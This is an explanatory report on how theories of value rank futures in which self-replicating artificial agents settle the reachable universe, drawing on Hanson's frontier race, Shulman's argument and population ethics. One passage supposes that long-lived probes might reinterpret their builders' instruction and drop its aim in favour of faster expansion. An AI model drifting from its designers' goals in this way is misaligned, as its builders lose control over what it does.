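# How theories of value judge long-run space colonisation by fast, capable artificial agents

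## What is being compared

Space colonisation is the founding of self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth. Most discussion of it concerns people living on the Moon or Mars. Over the longest timescales, colonisation could extend to other galaxies, and the settlers would more likely be artificial agents. These are machines that pursue goals, copy themselves and travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) judges that journeys lasting millions of years would be particularly difficult for biological humans. Machines could still carry the information needed to rebuild human bodies or minds on arrival, so settlement by machines need not exclude people.

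This report compares futures in which fast, capable artificial agents settle everything within reach. On some theories, a future's value depends on the well-being of whoever lives in it, or on how little suffering it contains. On others, it depends on the variety of life, the level of technology, or the spread itself. Applying any of these standards requires knowing what the agents could physically do and how the futures being compared differ.

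### Probes, reach and the frontier

The basic tool is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that uses local material to build and launch copies of itself. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), simulations suggest that the Galaxy would contain at most about a thousand ordinary exploration probes at any time, if each lasts a million years. By contrast, self-replicating probes could spread through the whole Galaxy.

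Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send such a probe to every galaxy within range. They assumed a replicator of 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit. They based the 30-gram figure on acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram, because an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. The replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, gather energy and material, and build the equipment for the next round of launches. To power the first round, they proposed dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. In their most energy-intensive case, the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output with 30-gram replicators, or about 11,400 years of it with 500-tonne ones.

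These figures are estimates of what known physics allows, and nobody has built any of the technology. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their weakest assumptions to be the efficiency of the rockets that slow the probe down and the amount of dust between galaxies. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assumed, getting beyond our own small group of galaxies would become problematic.

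An older objection concerns motive. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports an estimate that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the Galaxy in about 200 million years. It also reports the reply of the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that, if the copying grew exponentially, a single probe could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years, and that any species clever enough to build one would see the danger. This is a good reason to design probes carefully, but a weaker reason to expect no probes at all, because it requires every capable group to be equally prudent. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a single group with other ideas could start the process alone.

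Even the best probes could reach only part of the universe, because the expansion of space is accelerating and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of range. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that something leaving Earth now could ever arrive at. Ord, who calls it the affectable universe, puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years for a traveller at the speed of light. It contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. The limit depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that a substantially different model would require a new analysis.

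A ship that keeps up a constant speed can eventually cover a distance proportional to that speed, so the volume it can reach grows with the cube of its speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg count 116 million reachable galaxies at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. Even the last figure is well below Ord's 20 billion, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume probes that coast, and so lose speed as space expands, and because they count only bright galaxies.

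The frontier is the outer edge of the settled region, where agents are reaching unclaimed resources. In the simplest picture, it is a sphere growing outward from the home galaxy. It moves a little more slowly than the probes because they have to stop and build. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers probes that travel at 1% of the speed of light, in hops of up to 100 light years, and take 1,000 years to replicate. A 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years of flight, so with the pause to replicate, the frontier advances at ten elevenths of the probes' speed. Between galaxies, where a single flight lasts millions of years, the pauses barely slow the frontier.

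### Ends and means

Axiology is the part of ethics concerned with which outcomes are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value theory* (2008) describes it as mainly concerned with classifying what things are good, and how good they are. An axiology has to distinguish instrumental value from final value. Money has instrumental value because it is worth having for what it brings. Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and happiness is the usual example. Many philosophers call final value "intrinsic", as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Some reserve that word for value that depends only on the thing's own nature, but this distinction doesn't affect the comparison of futures.

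Almost any goal gives its holder a reason to gather resources. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* by going through the forms a theory of value can take. Some theories place value in states of the world, such as happiness or knowledge. Resources can be used to make and sustain happy minds, or to produce and store knowledge. Other theories place value in actions, which also use up resources. Sandberg et al. conclude that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources", and add that the resources need not be anyone's final goal.

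They also make an exception for theories on which value depends on contact, such as one that values knowledge shared across a whole civilisation. On those theories, expanding far beyond one supercluster of galaxies gains little, because the civilisation's parts will eventually lose contact with one another.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows how large that effect is. Let *v* be the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. A trip to a galaxy at distance *R* takes as long as light would need to cover *R*/*v*, and a signal home has to cover *R* again. Both have to fit within the farthest distance that light leaving now can ever travel, *R*<sub>max</sub>. A new colony can therefore report back only if

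*R*/*v* + *R* ≤ *R*<sub>max</sub>.

The whole settled sphere has radius *v* × *R*<sub>max</sub>, so the share of its volume from which a signal can ever reach home is 1/(1 + *v*)³. That share is one half at about 26% of the speed of light and falls to one eighth close to the speed of light.

Olson uses the result to test an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would still have reasons to harvest distant galaxies, such as fortifying the planet or building computers that plan better for it. Olson replies that such an agent would gain nothing from galaxies too far away to send anything back, so it would presumably stop before reaching them. Settlement would go further only if someone valued the far colonies for their own sake, or if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy.

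The size of a settlement is poor evidence of its value, because civilisations can expand for very different reasons. Among the motives Armstrong and Sandberg list are spreading happiness, escaping a dominant power and surviving a local disaster. A civilisation might even claim galaxies it does not want to use, posting "police probes" there to stop anyone else from taking them. It might expand exactly as fast as a civilisation that fills its galaxies with flourishing societies. Resources are useful for almost any goal, but that does not settle whether expansion could also have final value.

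### Four test futures

The table compares four imagined futures, using numbers invented for illustration. The reachable universe consists of 100 equal regions, each holding one unit of resources. Agents can use resources for travel, and each unit they don't use this way supports one unit of population. "Welfare" is how well life goes for each unit of population, where zero means a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

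| Future | Regions settled | Resources burnt on travel | Population | Welfare each | Kinds of life | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 98 | 10% | 88.2 | 1 | 100 | Highest possible |
| Uniform | 98 | 10% | 88.2 | 2 | 1 | Highest possible |
| Rapacious | 100 | 95% | 5 | *w*: +0.5, 0 or −0.5 | 1 (or, on another view, 50) | Highest possible |
| Restrained | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 10 | Short of the highest |

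In the flourishing future, agents spread fast and then use their resources to support many kinds of worthwhile life. They settle 98 regions and keep 90% of the resources, which gives a population of 88.2. In the uniform future, agents settle just as many regions and reach the same population, but they fill space with copies of one very happy kind of life. Each copy is twice as well off as anyone in the flourishing future.

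In the rapacious future, agents burn 95% of the resources to go faster, as competition at the frontier might lead them to do. They gain two extra regions but are left with a population of 5. Because volume grows with the cube of speed, a speed lead of about 0.7% is enough to produce that gain. In the restrained future, settlement stops close to home, with one region, ten kinds of life and technology that never reaches its limit.

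Two entries for the rapacious future stay open because they depend on what the agents turn out to be. The first is their welfare, *w*, which might be mildly positive, negative if they suffer, or zero if there is no one there to be well or badly off. Gottlieb (2023) argues in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that only a being capable of conscious experience can have any welfare, and a fast, capable machine may or may not be such a being. If the machines have no experience, their population is only a count of active agents. The second open entry is the number of kinds. A race for speed might lead all the agents to one design, or widely separated branches might grow apart and produce 50.

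The model simplifies a good deal, most of all in the restrained future's share of space and the energy needed for travel. By Ord's count, our own group has 55 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, or about one in 360 million, so a civilisation that stayed at home would give up far more than 99% of what it could reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, launches need so little energy that even 10% is a generous allowance, and 95% makes sense only for agents that keep using more energy to gain a tiny advantage.

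The table also omits timing. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could get up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computation from its energy by waiting for the universe to cool, though other researchers have questioned the strategy. If anything like that is right, most of the lives in any of these futures would come long after settlement ended. The population figures are best read as totals over the whole of a future, and fuel burnt early as reducing the number of later lives.

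### Value, prediction and choice

Disputes about space settlement often mix up three questions: what has value, what the settlers would be like, and what anyone should do about it.

Two people with the same axiology can disagree about the rapacious future because they predict different values of *w*. One thinks it terrible because she expects the agents to suffer, while the other thinks it merely empty because he expects them to feel nothing. People can also agree on every fact about the uniform future and still disagree about how good it is, because only some of them give variety final value. No discovery about the agents would settle that second disagreement.

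A single claim can involve both prediction and value. Gottlieb asks whether the expected value of the long-run future is positive, and answers that this depends partly on the ratio of happiness to suffering in it, which is a matter of prediction, and partly on how much weight one gives to suffering relative to happiness, which is a matter of value. People who disagree about whether the total is positive or negative can prolong the argument by not saying which of the two they disagree on.

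Even someone sure of the answers to the other two questions still has to work out what to do. On the simplest form of consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has intrinsically better consequences. Many moral theories add limits on what one may do even for the sake of a better outcome. Gottlieb allows for such limits by saying that we ought to settle space if doing so leads to more welfare than not settling it, but only "after accounting for any side-constraints". These limits are not always separate from a theory of value. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, notes in its entry on axiology that some people include them in the theory of value itself, so that an outcome counts as better the fewer rights violations it contains.

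The table leaves out how likely each future is. A civilisation can choose when to launch, how to design its probes and what rules they should follow, but these choices only make some futures more likely than others. Two people could rank all four futures identically and still disagree about whether to launch, if only one of them trusts the probes to follow their instructions for a billion years.

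## How settlers become rapacious

In the table, "rapacious" describes the agents' behaviour, which is to burn 95% of the resources they reach in order to go faster. The word can also describe a motive, wanting expansion for its own sake, or a result, a settled universe with little of worth in it. Imagined futures often combine all three, but each can occur without the others.

Rapacious behaviour, a love of expansion and empty galaxies can each occur without the other two. Two civilisations that both want to fill galaxies with happy people might burn half their resources racing each other, even though neither wants expansion for its own sake, and still support a great many good lives with the other half. Some settlers might love moving outward but gain nothing from extra fuel past a certain speed, so they would burn little and leave each galaxy to companions who prefer to stay and live well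 there. A civilisation that posts Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes" needs hardly any fuel and may have no love of expansion, yet the galaxies it guards stay empty.

Under most theories of value, the worth of colonisation depends on its result. Applying these theories therefore requires knowing when rapacious behaviour produces a rapacious motive, and when either the behaviour or the motive leaves little of value behind.

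### Hanson's race

Competition could make settlers rapacious whatever they wanted at the start. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled mathematically how this might happen, partly to work out what traces an alien colonisation wave would leave. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he used the same reasoning to describe our descendants a million years from now.

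In the model, an oasis is any concentrated source of usable resources, such as a star, surrounded by near-empty space. A seed, which might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship, lands there and builds mines, factories and launchers. The colony then launches new seeds towards oases further out, but most seeds fail on the way. Because seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it.

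Colonies differ in how long they wait before launching seeds, how fast the seeds fly and how far they go. Colonies with the highest average speed, counting waiting time as well as flight time, reach new oases first, and their descendants tend to inherit their habits. Slower lineages fall behind and find the best oases taken. Eventually, only descendants of the fastest colonies remain at the leading edge.

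Hanson writes this as a maximisation problem. Colonies at a stable frontier follow the strategy that solves

maximise *x*/*T* subject to *G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* · *A*) ≥ 1.

- *x* is the distance a seed travels between oases, and *T* is the time from one landing to the next, so *x*/*T* is the average speed of advance.
- *v* is the seed's speed in flight. The flight takes *x*/*v*, which leaves *T* − *x*/*v* for the colony to grow before it launches.
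- *R* is the amount of resources the colony has after growing for that long, minus the fixed cost of its launching equipment.
- *C* is the cost of launching each seed. It depends on the seed's speed and on its hardness, meaning how well it withstands the journey.
- *A* is the number of seeds a colony has to launch for one to survive the flight, on average. It rises with distance.

Dividing *R* by *C* gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing again by *A* gives *G*, the number that arrive. The condition *G* ≥ 1 means a lineage must at least replace itself.

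Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony has a million units of resources and each seed uses 10, so it launches 100,000 seeds. If one seed in 1,000 survives, *G* is 100 and the lineage multiplies a hundredfold in each generation. A rival lineage that launched sooner, or aimed for oases further away, would have fewer surviving seeds but would still grow, and it would pull ahead. A third lineage could then overtake the rival in the same way. This stops only when *G* has fallen to 1, which gives Hanson's first result. At a stable frontier, on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to colonise another, which in the example means losing the other 99,999 to gain speed.

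The losses make tough seeds extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction per light year is constant, *A* grows exponentially with distance, and halving the risk replaces *A* with its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. Under the same assumption, frontier colonists don't launch until their colony's growth rate has begun to fall.

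Hanson concludes that selection would make colonists at the leading edge value mainly whatever keeps them there, so rapacious behaviour could produce a rapacious motive. A second equation in the model extends the idea to colonists further back. It sets the value of landing at an oasis equal to the expected number of new colonies founded by its seeds, multiplied by the value of a colony where they land, regardless of anything else about life at the oasis.

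### What the race leaves behind

Hanson compares the colonisation wave to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind want to catch up, so they ignore resources that support only slow growth. They might not collect most of a star's light or extract much of its mass, because such projects take too long to yield a return. Hanson uses this to explain how a wave could have passed through our part of the Galaxy without our noticing. He reports that a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that matter around each star intercepted less than 1% of its light.

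If the racers leave most starlight and stellar mass alone, they may destroy only a small share of what a patient civilisation could use. Neither of Hanson's works estimates that share. His model gives a reason to expect a race, but the 95% loss in the rapacious future is a much stronger assumption.

In the later work, Hanson also considers who might live in the regions the race has passed. He argues that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay put at oases far behind the frontier, because selection works against this only weakly. A few such colonists could develop their own oasis and then resettle the deserted ones nearby until the region is full.

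Colonists who stay put would also be hard to dislodge, because Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis isn't worth the resources it takes. A region's character would then depend for a long time on the traits of the first colonists to stay there, which Hanson thinks could be fairly arbitrary. Since most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, these colonists would affect the value of the whole more than the racers would.

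The race depends on several assumptions. Technology has stopped improving and is almost equally available to everyone. Colonists have varied personalities, pass them on reliably and go through enough generations for the fastest to win. No authority holds them all to one standard. Hanson thinks a strong government at home could enforce one at first, because later, richer expeditions could overrun any deviant colony. The government would lose that power once growth at home slows and the colonists are far enough away.

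He also assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in a single voyage, so colonists have to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes contradict this assumption because they would fly directly from the Sun to every reachable galaxy. If such probes work, settlement between galaxies might take only one generation, giving selection almost no chance to act. Colonists could still race from star to star within each galaxy, but that race would be much shorter.

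Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He says he is neither praising nor criticising this future. Frontier life would be as hard as the lives of most wild animals, or of most people who have lived at subsistence level, but he thinks colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives". He says that whether the prospect attracts or repels him depends on the realistic alternatives.

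### Racing first and living later

Selection at the frontier acts on behaviour, so a settler who races to expand as a means to some later goal can survive selection as well as one who values expansion for its own sake. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), an essay that generalises Hanson's idea, treats this as a better reason to doubt that selection on values will be strong than the hope that advanced civilisations will all discover the same moral truth.

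The essay argues that some values lead their holders to claim more territory, so we should expect to find those values among the most powerful civilisations. This selection could happen between civilisations or among groups within one. According to the essay, competition within a civilisation will probably matter far more, unless the civilisation fixes its values before selection can change them. The essay calls its thesis trivially true but leaves the size of the effect open.

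As *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* reports, Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that the effect could be very small. He compared "Eudaimonians", who want to create people leading rich and happy lives, with "Locusts", who want only to expand. He expected the Eudaimonians to be nearly as good at claiming territory, because they could settle space as fast as possible and create happy lives later.

The first step in the argument is that instructions to create welfare later might add very little to the mass of the Eudaimonians' probes. Any self-replicating probe needs a system able to navigate and build, and a huge store of technical knowledge. The instructions might enlarge that store by a billionth, and the store itself has little mass compared with the probe's fuel, shielding and machinery. The instructions could even be a simple command to obey messages that arrive later.

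Suppose the addition slows the probe by a trillionth. When the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light year behind, which light covers in less than four days. Collisions in flight, or chance differences in the distances between stars, would have a larger effect.

Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years leaves far too little room for a civilisation that is faster by one part in a trillion to surround a slower one. In endless territory it would do so, because its lead would grow to a trillion light years over a trillion trillion light years. The limit also means the Eudaimonians can eventually stop burning resources, since extra speed gains them less as unclaimed space runs out, and the last colonies have nowhere left to send seeds.

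The probes would also have to keep their original purpose. In living things, copying errors supply much of the variation that selection acts on. A probe can keep several copies of its instructions, compare them and repair any differences with error-correcting codes. Lasting changes should then be many orders of magnitude rarer than in biology.

Hanson's account of stay-put colonists allows for this strategy, but it would work on a large scale only if patient lineages held much of the frontier from the start. They would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. That takes a lot of foresight and self-control, although designers might find it easier to build self-control into a probe than to find people who have it.

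The patient settlers must also be able to defend what they have. Hanson assumes that defence against invasion takes few resources, but he allows that an attacker might have enough resources to build long-range weapons able to destroy an oasis. If so, the Eudaimonians would have to keep devoting resources to defence, or use what they had before someone destroyed it. Using it early would forfeit whatever they could have gained by waiting for the universe to cool.

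Error correction preserves the wording of an instruction, but agents that learn and redesign themselves over a billion years might come to interpret "rich and happy lives" very differently. If even one lineage dropped the aim and expanded faster as a result, Hanson's selection could begin again. Someone also has to want the instruction in the probe, even though it brings the builder no personal return. But launching probes takes a huge effort, and people are more likely to support it if the probes will eventually create something they care about, and not just more probes.

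Commenters on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* also doubted that selection would be strong. One thought it would be extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them, because strong selection requires many different agents to compete over a long period. Another observed that, with efficient enough engines, even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel at close to the speed of light, so the most expansionist could hardly go faster.

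Hanson's selection also acts mainly at the frontier. Settlers in the interior, who will eventually be the vast majority, may descend from fast expanders, but they no longer face the same pressure. If values hardly change, these settlers will be about as expansionist as the keenest founders, but no more so. If values change a great deal, ruthless racers may come to dominate the frontier, but settlers in the interior will change too, under conditions that favour those who last a long time and use materials efficiently.

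### How much burning is worth it

How much racers burn depends on what they gain by it. Close to the speed of light, a small gain in speed takes much more energy. A probe of mass *m* has kinetic energy (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light, *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²), and *v* is the probe's speed as a fraction of *c*. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and increases the volume within reach by about 2.8%. Going on to 99.99% more than triples the energy again, for less than 0.3% more volume. A probe that slows down with rockets also has to carry the fuel for that, which further increases the energy needed for each step.

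Because launches use few resources at first, agents who wanted to use their resources could take a few of these steps, but they would then have good reason to stop. If burning resources only increases speed, losses of 95% seem to require agents who don't mind the waste.

Racers could also compete by sending more probes to each target, or by sending armed escorts, and here the waste might be greater. Suppose two groups each own half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second, empty galaxy. They will divide it in proportion to what each spends on the contest. If the first group spends *a* and the second spends *b*, the first ends up with

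0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*),

where 1 stands for the resources of a whole galaxy. Neither group can do better by changing its own spending when both spend 0.25. Each then finishes with 0.75. They have burnt half of their original resources to arrive at an equal split, and if they had agreed on that split beforehand, each would have had 1.

Both groups in a contest like this would prefer to avoid the waste, so they have a reason to want an agreement. An agreement may be hard to enforce across light years, but better technology might help them keep it.

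The result changes if one of the groups values burning resources for its own sake. That group will burn its whole 0.5 whatever the other does. The other group's best response is to burn about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with about 0.59 in total. The two groups could still bargain over territory, and the group that wants to save resources might end up with more that way. But a promise to cut waste would give the other group no reason to agree, because it doesn't regard burning as a loss.

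### Where good aims are a handicap

Shulman's argument is an example of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good aims can copy any rival's strategy and so compete on equal terms. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that a player need not lose because that player could use any winning strategy the opponent had. The assumption is plausible when both sides want resources for later use. A civilisation that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and they differ only in what they finally build.

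The assumption fails if winning requires destroying the resources one wanted to use. Suppose agents could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning a whole galaxy. Even the paperclip-makers would think this absurd and would gladly agree with the Eudaimonians that neither side should do it. But Locusts would do it anyway, and the Eudaimonians could keep up only by burning the galaxies where they had hoped to create happy lives.

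Good aims can be a handicap in other ways. A civilisation may refuse to lie or break promises, or may have to protect fragile human bodies. Less reflective rivals may gain ground because they don't stop to ask whether the race serves their aims. A comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* describes a hypothetical case in which the only route to the highest technology involves creating computer processes that suffer. A civilisation that refused to create them would lose to rivals that did, including those that cared about the suffering but wanted to get ahead.

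How much everyone else would lose to Locusts depends heavily on how hard it is to defend a galaxy. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it with few resources, the Locusts get only what they reach first. Someone who thought this was 80% likely, and expected the Locusts to take everything otherwise, would expect to lose about 20% of the future's value to them. The full expected loss would be larger, because this figure leaves out the galaxies that the Locusts reach first and burn.

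The 80% is also little more than a guess. An attacker has to send forces across enormous distances, which favours the defender. But the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot move. Some physicists also take seriously the possibility of vacuum decay, a shift of space to a lower energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If agents could trigger it deliberately, even a small group could destroy territory it could not conquer.

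### Whether competition can create good values

Competition has so far appeared only as a threat to good values, but Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote that it also produced human values. He was speaking at the Post-AGI Workshop, a meeting about the world after artificial general intelligence, and asked whether perhaps trillions of competing AI systems would all turn into identical agents that maximise power and reproduction.

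Millidge first points to plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single best species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others do well by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. This process, called frequency-dependent selection, explains how competition can sustain many kinds of life, though Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values.

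Millidge argues that competition favours affection and friendship, because a group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. Anger at cheats helps hold the group together, because it leads people to punish the cheats. Human cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and charity, which each generation could teach to the next. Many other animals have similar drives, and Millidge takes this as a sign that artificial agents might develop them as well.

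On Millidge's account, agents develop moral values only if they have roughly equal power, gain from trade, communicate well, remember one another from earlier meetings, and can't calculate every consequence of what they do. A rule against stealing is a shortcut for agents who can't work out whether each theft would benefit them. Very intelligent agents might do the calculation every time. They could still cooperate, and their society might look like a civilisation, but Millidge says they wouldn't have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

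Hanson's frontier meets few of these conditions. Seeds fly outward into empty space, and messages between colonies take years. Hanson expects little interaction between colonies at the leading edge, so a colony that cheats its neighbour may never meet it again. He does suggest that a very intense race could favour "threads", lines of related colonies that cooperate to exclude outsiders and avoid sending seeds to the same oasis. Millidge's argument fits the interior better, because settlers there stay put, deal with the same neighbours for a very long time and can't easily conquer them.

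Even in the interior, agents that cooperate aren't necessarily good. An agent can be completely reliable towards useful partners and have no concern for anyone too weak to offer something in return. Kindness may have spread among humans because it went along with success, but much stronger selection for success could remove it wherever kinder agents were less successful.

Millidge replies that relaxing competition isn't a solution either. He thinks that when agents are free of competition, their values mostly drift at random, often towards things we wouldn't value at all. A critic can agree about drift and still deny that competition does any better. If neither competition nor its absence reliably produces good values, a good future depends on agents who already care about what is good and have enough power to act on it.

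## The amount of well-being

Theories that judge futures by well-being need a fixed zero on the welfare scale. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga assign zero to a life that is no better or worse for the person living it than a life without experiences. A life is worth living if its well-being is above zero and not if it is below.

The futures also have to be comparable when they contain different numbers of people. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main ways of doing this. With *N* for the number of lives and *Q* for their average welfare, three of them are:

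- **Total view:** value = *N* × *Q*. An outcome is as good as the sum of welfare in it.
- **Average view:** value = *Q*. The number of lives makes no difference in itself.
- **Critical-level view:** value = *N* × (*Q* − *α*). Here *α* is a fixed level of welfare, usually above zero, and adding a life improves an outcome only if that life goes better than *α*.

The total view is the special case of the critical-level view in which *α* is zero.

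Person-affecting views are harder to express as a formula. They start from the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

With a critical level of 0.6, the test futures have these values:

| Future | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
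|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 88.2 | 1 | 35.3 |
| Uniform | 176.4 | 2 | 123.5 |
| Rapacious | 5*w* (2.5 at *w* = +0.5) | *w* | −0.5 at *w* = +0.5 |
| Restrained | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The uniform future ranks first in every column. It would still rank first if its people were only 1% better off than those in the flourishing future, because none of the formulas includes a term for the number of kinds of life. Anyone who thinks the flourishing future is better must either value variety for its own sake or deny that a repeated life counts in full each time.

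On the average view, the flourishing and restrained futures are equally good. Settling 97 more regions adds no value, because the people there are no happier than those at home. A single region at a welfare of 2.01 would be better than the whole uniform future.

The total and critical-level views disagree about the rapacious future when its agents are mildly happy. On the total view, it has 2.5 times the value of the restrained future, even though the agents have burnt 95% of what they reached. On the critical-level view, it is worse than both the restrained future and a future with no one at all. The rapacious future is better than the restrained one only if its agents' welfare exceeds 0.2 on the total view, or 0.68 on the critical-level view.

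The views disagree more when the proportions are realistic. If the restrained future had only our own group of galaxies, agents who burnt 95% of everything within reach would still have 18 million times as much left. On the total view, the rapacious future would then be better if its agents had almost any positive welfare. On the critical-level view, the verdict would depend almost entirely on whether the agents' welfare was above or below *α*.

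A strict person-affecting view does not rank outcomes by the settlers' happiness, because none of the settlers exists yet and different decisions about settlement would bring different people into existence. It counts only the effects on people who exist whichever decision is made, and the table does not include those effects.

### The argument from more lives

The best-known case for settling space rests on how many people could live there. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give estimates by Newberry of the number of future lives. There would be about 10<sup>14</sup> if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted about a million years, 10<sup>27</sup> if it settled the Solar System, and 10<sup>36</sup> if it settled the Milky Way. If conscious digital minds are possible, the figure for the Milky Way rises to 10<sup>45</sup>. The argument from these numbers to the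 value of settlement has four premises:

1. Wide settlement would allow far more lives than staying near home.
2. On average, those lives would be good for the people living them.
3. Adding good lives makes an outcome better, and each extra life adds as much as the one before.
4. Settlement would not destroy or prevent anything valuable enough to outweigh those lives.

It follows that a future with wide settlement is far better than one without it.

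The factual premise about numbers can hold even if settlement is unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> to the expected number of lives. They know of no scientific obstacle to settlement, so they think near-certainty that it won't happen would be overconfident.

But these are estimates of how many lives the resources could support, not of how good those lives would be. If the settlers' average welfare were −0.5, the same numbers would count just as heavily against settlement.

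Of the four views, only the total view makes it true without qualification that adding good lives improves an outcome. On the critical-level view, this is true only if "good" means better than *α*. On the average view, extra people improve an outcome only if they are happier than average, and each adds less as the population grows. On strict person-affecting views, the premise is false. Some philosophers accept that good lives add value but think the total has an upper limit, in which case galaxies settled later might add very little.

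Other kinds of value are relevant to the last premise. A person could accept all the claims about welfare and still think settlement made things worse overall if it wiped out most of the variety in the universe.

### The repugnant conclusion

The standard objection to the total view, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that it leads to what he named the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives his version: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. This follows from the total view because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed sum.

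The problem remains even if resources are limited, because settlers may be able to choose what kinds of mind to create. Suppose they could build minds that each need only 1/200 of the resources of a person in the flourishing future and have a welfare of 0.01. The resources that support 88.2 units of flourishing people would support 17,640 units of these minds. Their total welfare would be 176.4, twice that of the flourishing future. On the total view, the settlers should build the barely happy minds. On the critical-level view, with *α* at 0.6, the result would be very bad, with a value of about −10,400.

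Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, uses the repugnant conclusion against MacAskill and other advocates of space settlement, whom he calls New Futurists. He argues that they multiply the number of future people without asking how good their lives would be, and that the lives they describe, those of uploaded minds in swarms of tiny robots, would be worse than ours. He also notes that MacAskill considers the repugnant conclusion less repugnant than it first seems.

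Tabas goes too far when he claims that the case for settlement would still hold if all future people lived the worst lives imaginable. On the total view, such lives have negative welfare, so more of them would make things worse. In the passage Tabas quotes, MacAskill also includes the condition that the future society should be thriving.

The case for settlement doesn't always trade quality of life for numbers. People in the flourishing future are as well off as people in the restrained future, and there are 88 times as many of them, so one can prefer the flourishing future without accepting anything like Parfit's conclusion. Tabas's objection has more force against someone who prefers the rapacious future to the restrained one, because that person accepts worse lives in return for more of them.

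Defenders of the total view often question the intuition behind the objection. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, gives several reasons to distrust it. People have a poor grasp of very large numbers. They may imagine belonging to one of the two populations, and so choose the one they would rather join. They may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, when by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it.

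The last of these replies is less comforting for artificial minds. If people find it hard to picture a human life just above zero, designers may find it much harder to tell where zero lies for a new kind of mind. If they aimed for 0.01 and got −0.01, a total of 176.4 would become −176.4. So even someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion has a practical reason to give settlers lives well above zero.

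A stronger reply is that one can reach the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view. Parfit argues for this with the mere addition paradox, which can be applied to colonies. A home galaxy has one unit of people with a welfare of 1. They found a colony in an empty galaxy, where another unit of people live at 0.5, and nobody at home loses anything. It is hard to see how this could make things worse. Later, both galaxies move to 0.8. This looks like an improvement, because total and average welfare have risen and the inequality has gone. Two galaxies at 0.8 must then be better than one at 1. Repeating the two steps leads to the conclusion that a vast population with welfare barely above zero is better than the original one.

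Avoiding that result requires rejecting a step. On the average view, and on a critical-level view with *α* at 0.6, founding the colony does make things worse, although everyone in it is glad to be alive. A more radical option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists this among the possible ways to avoid the result.

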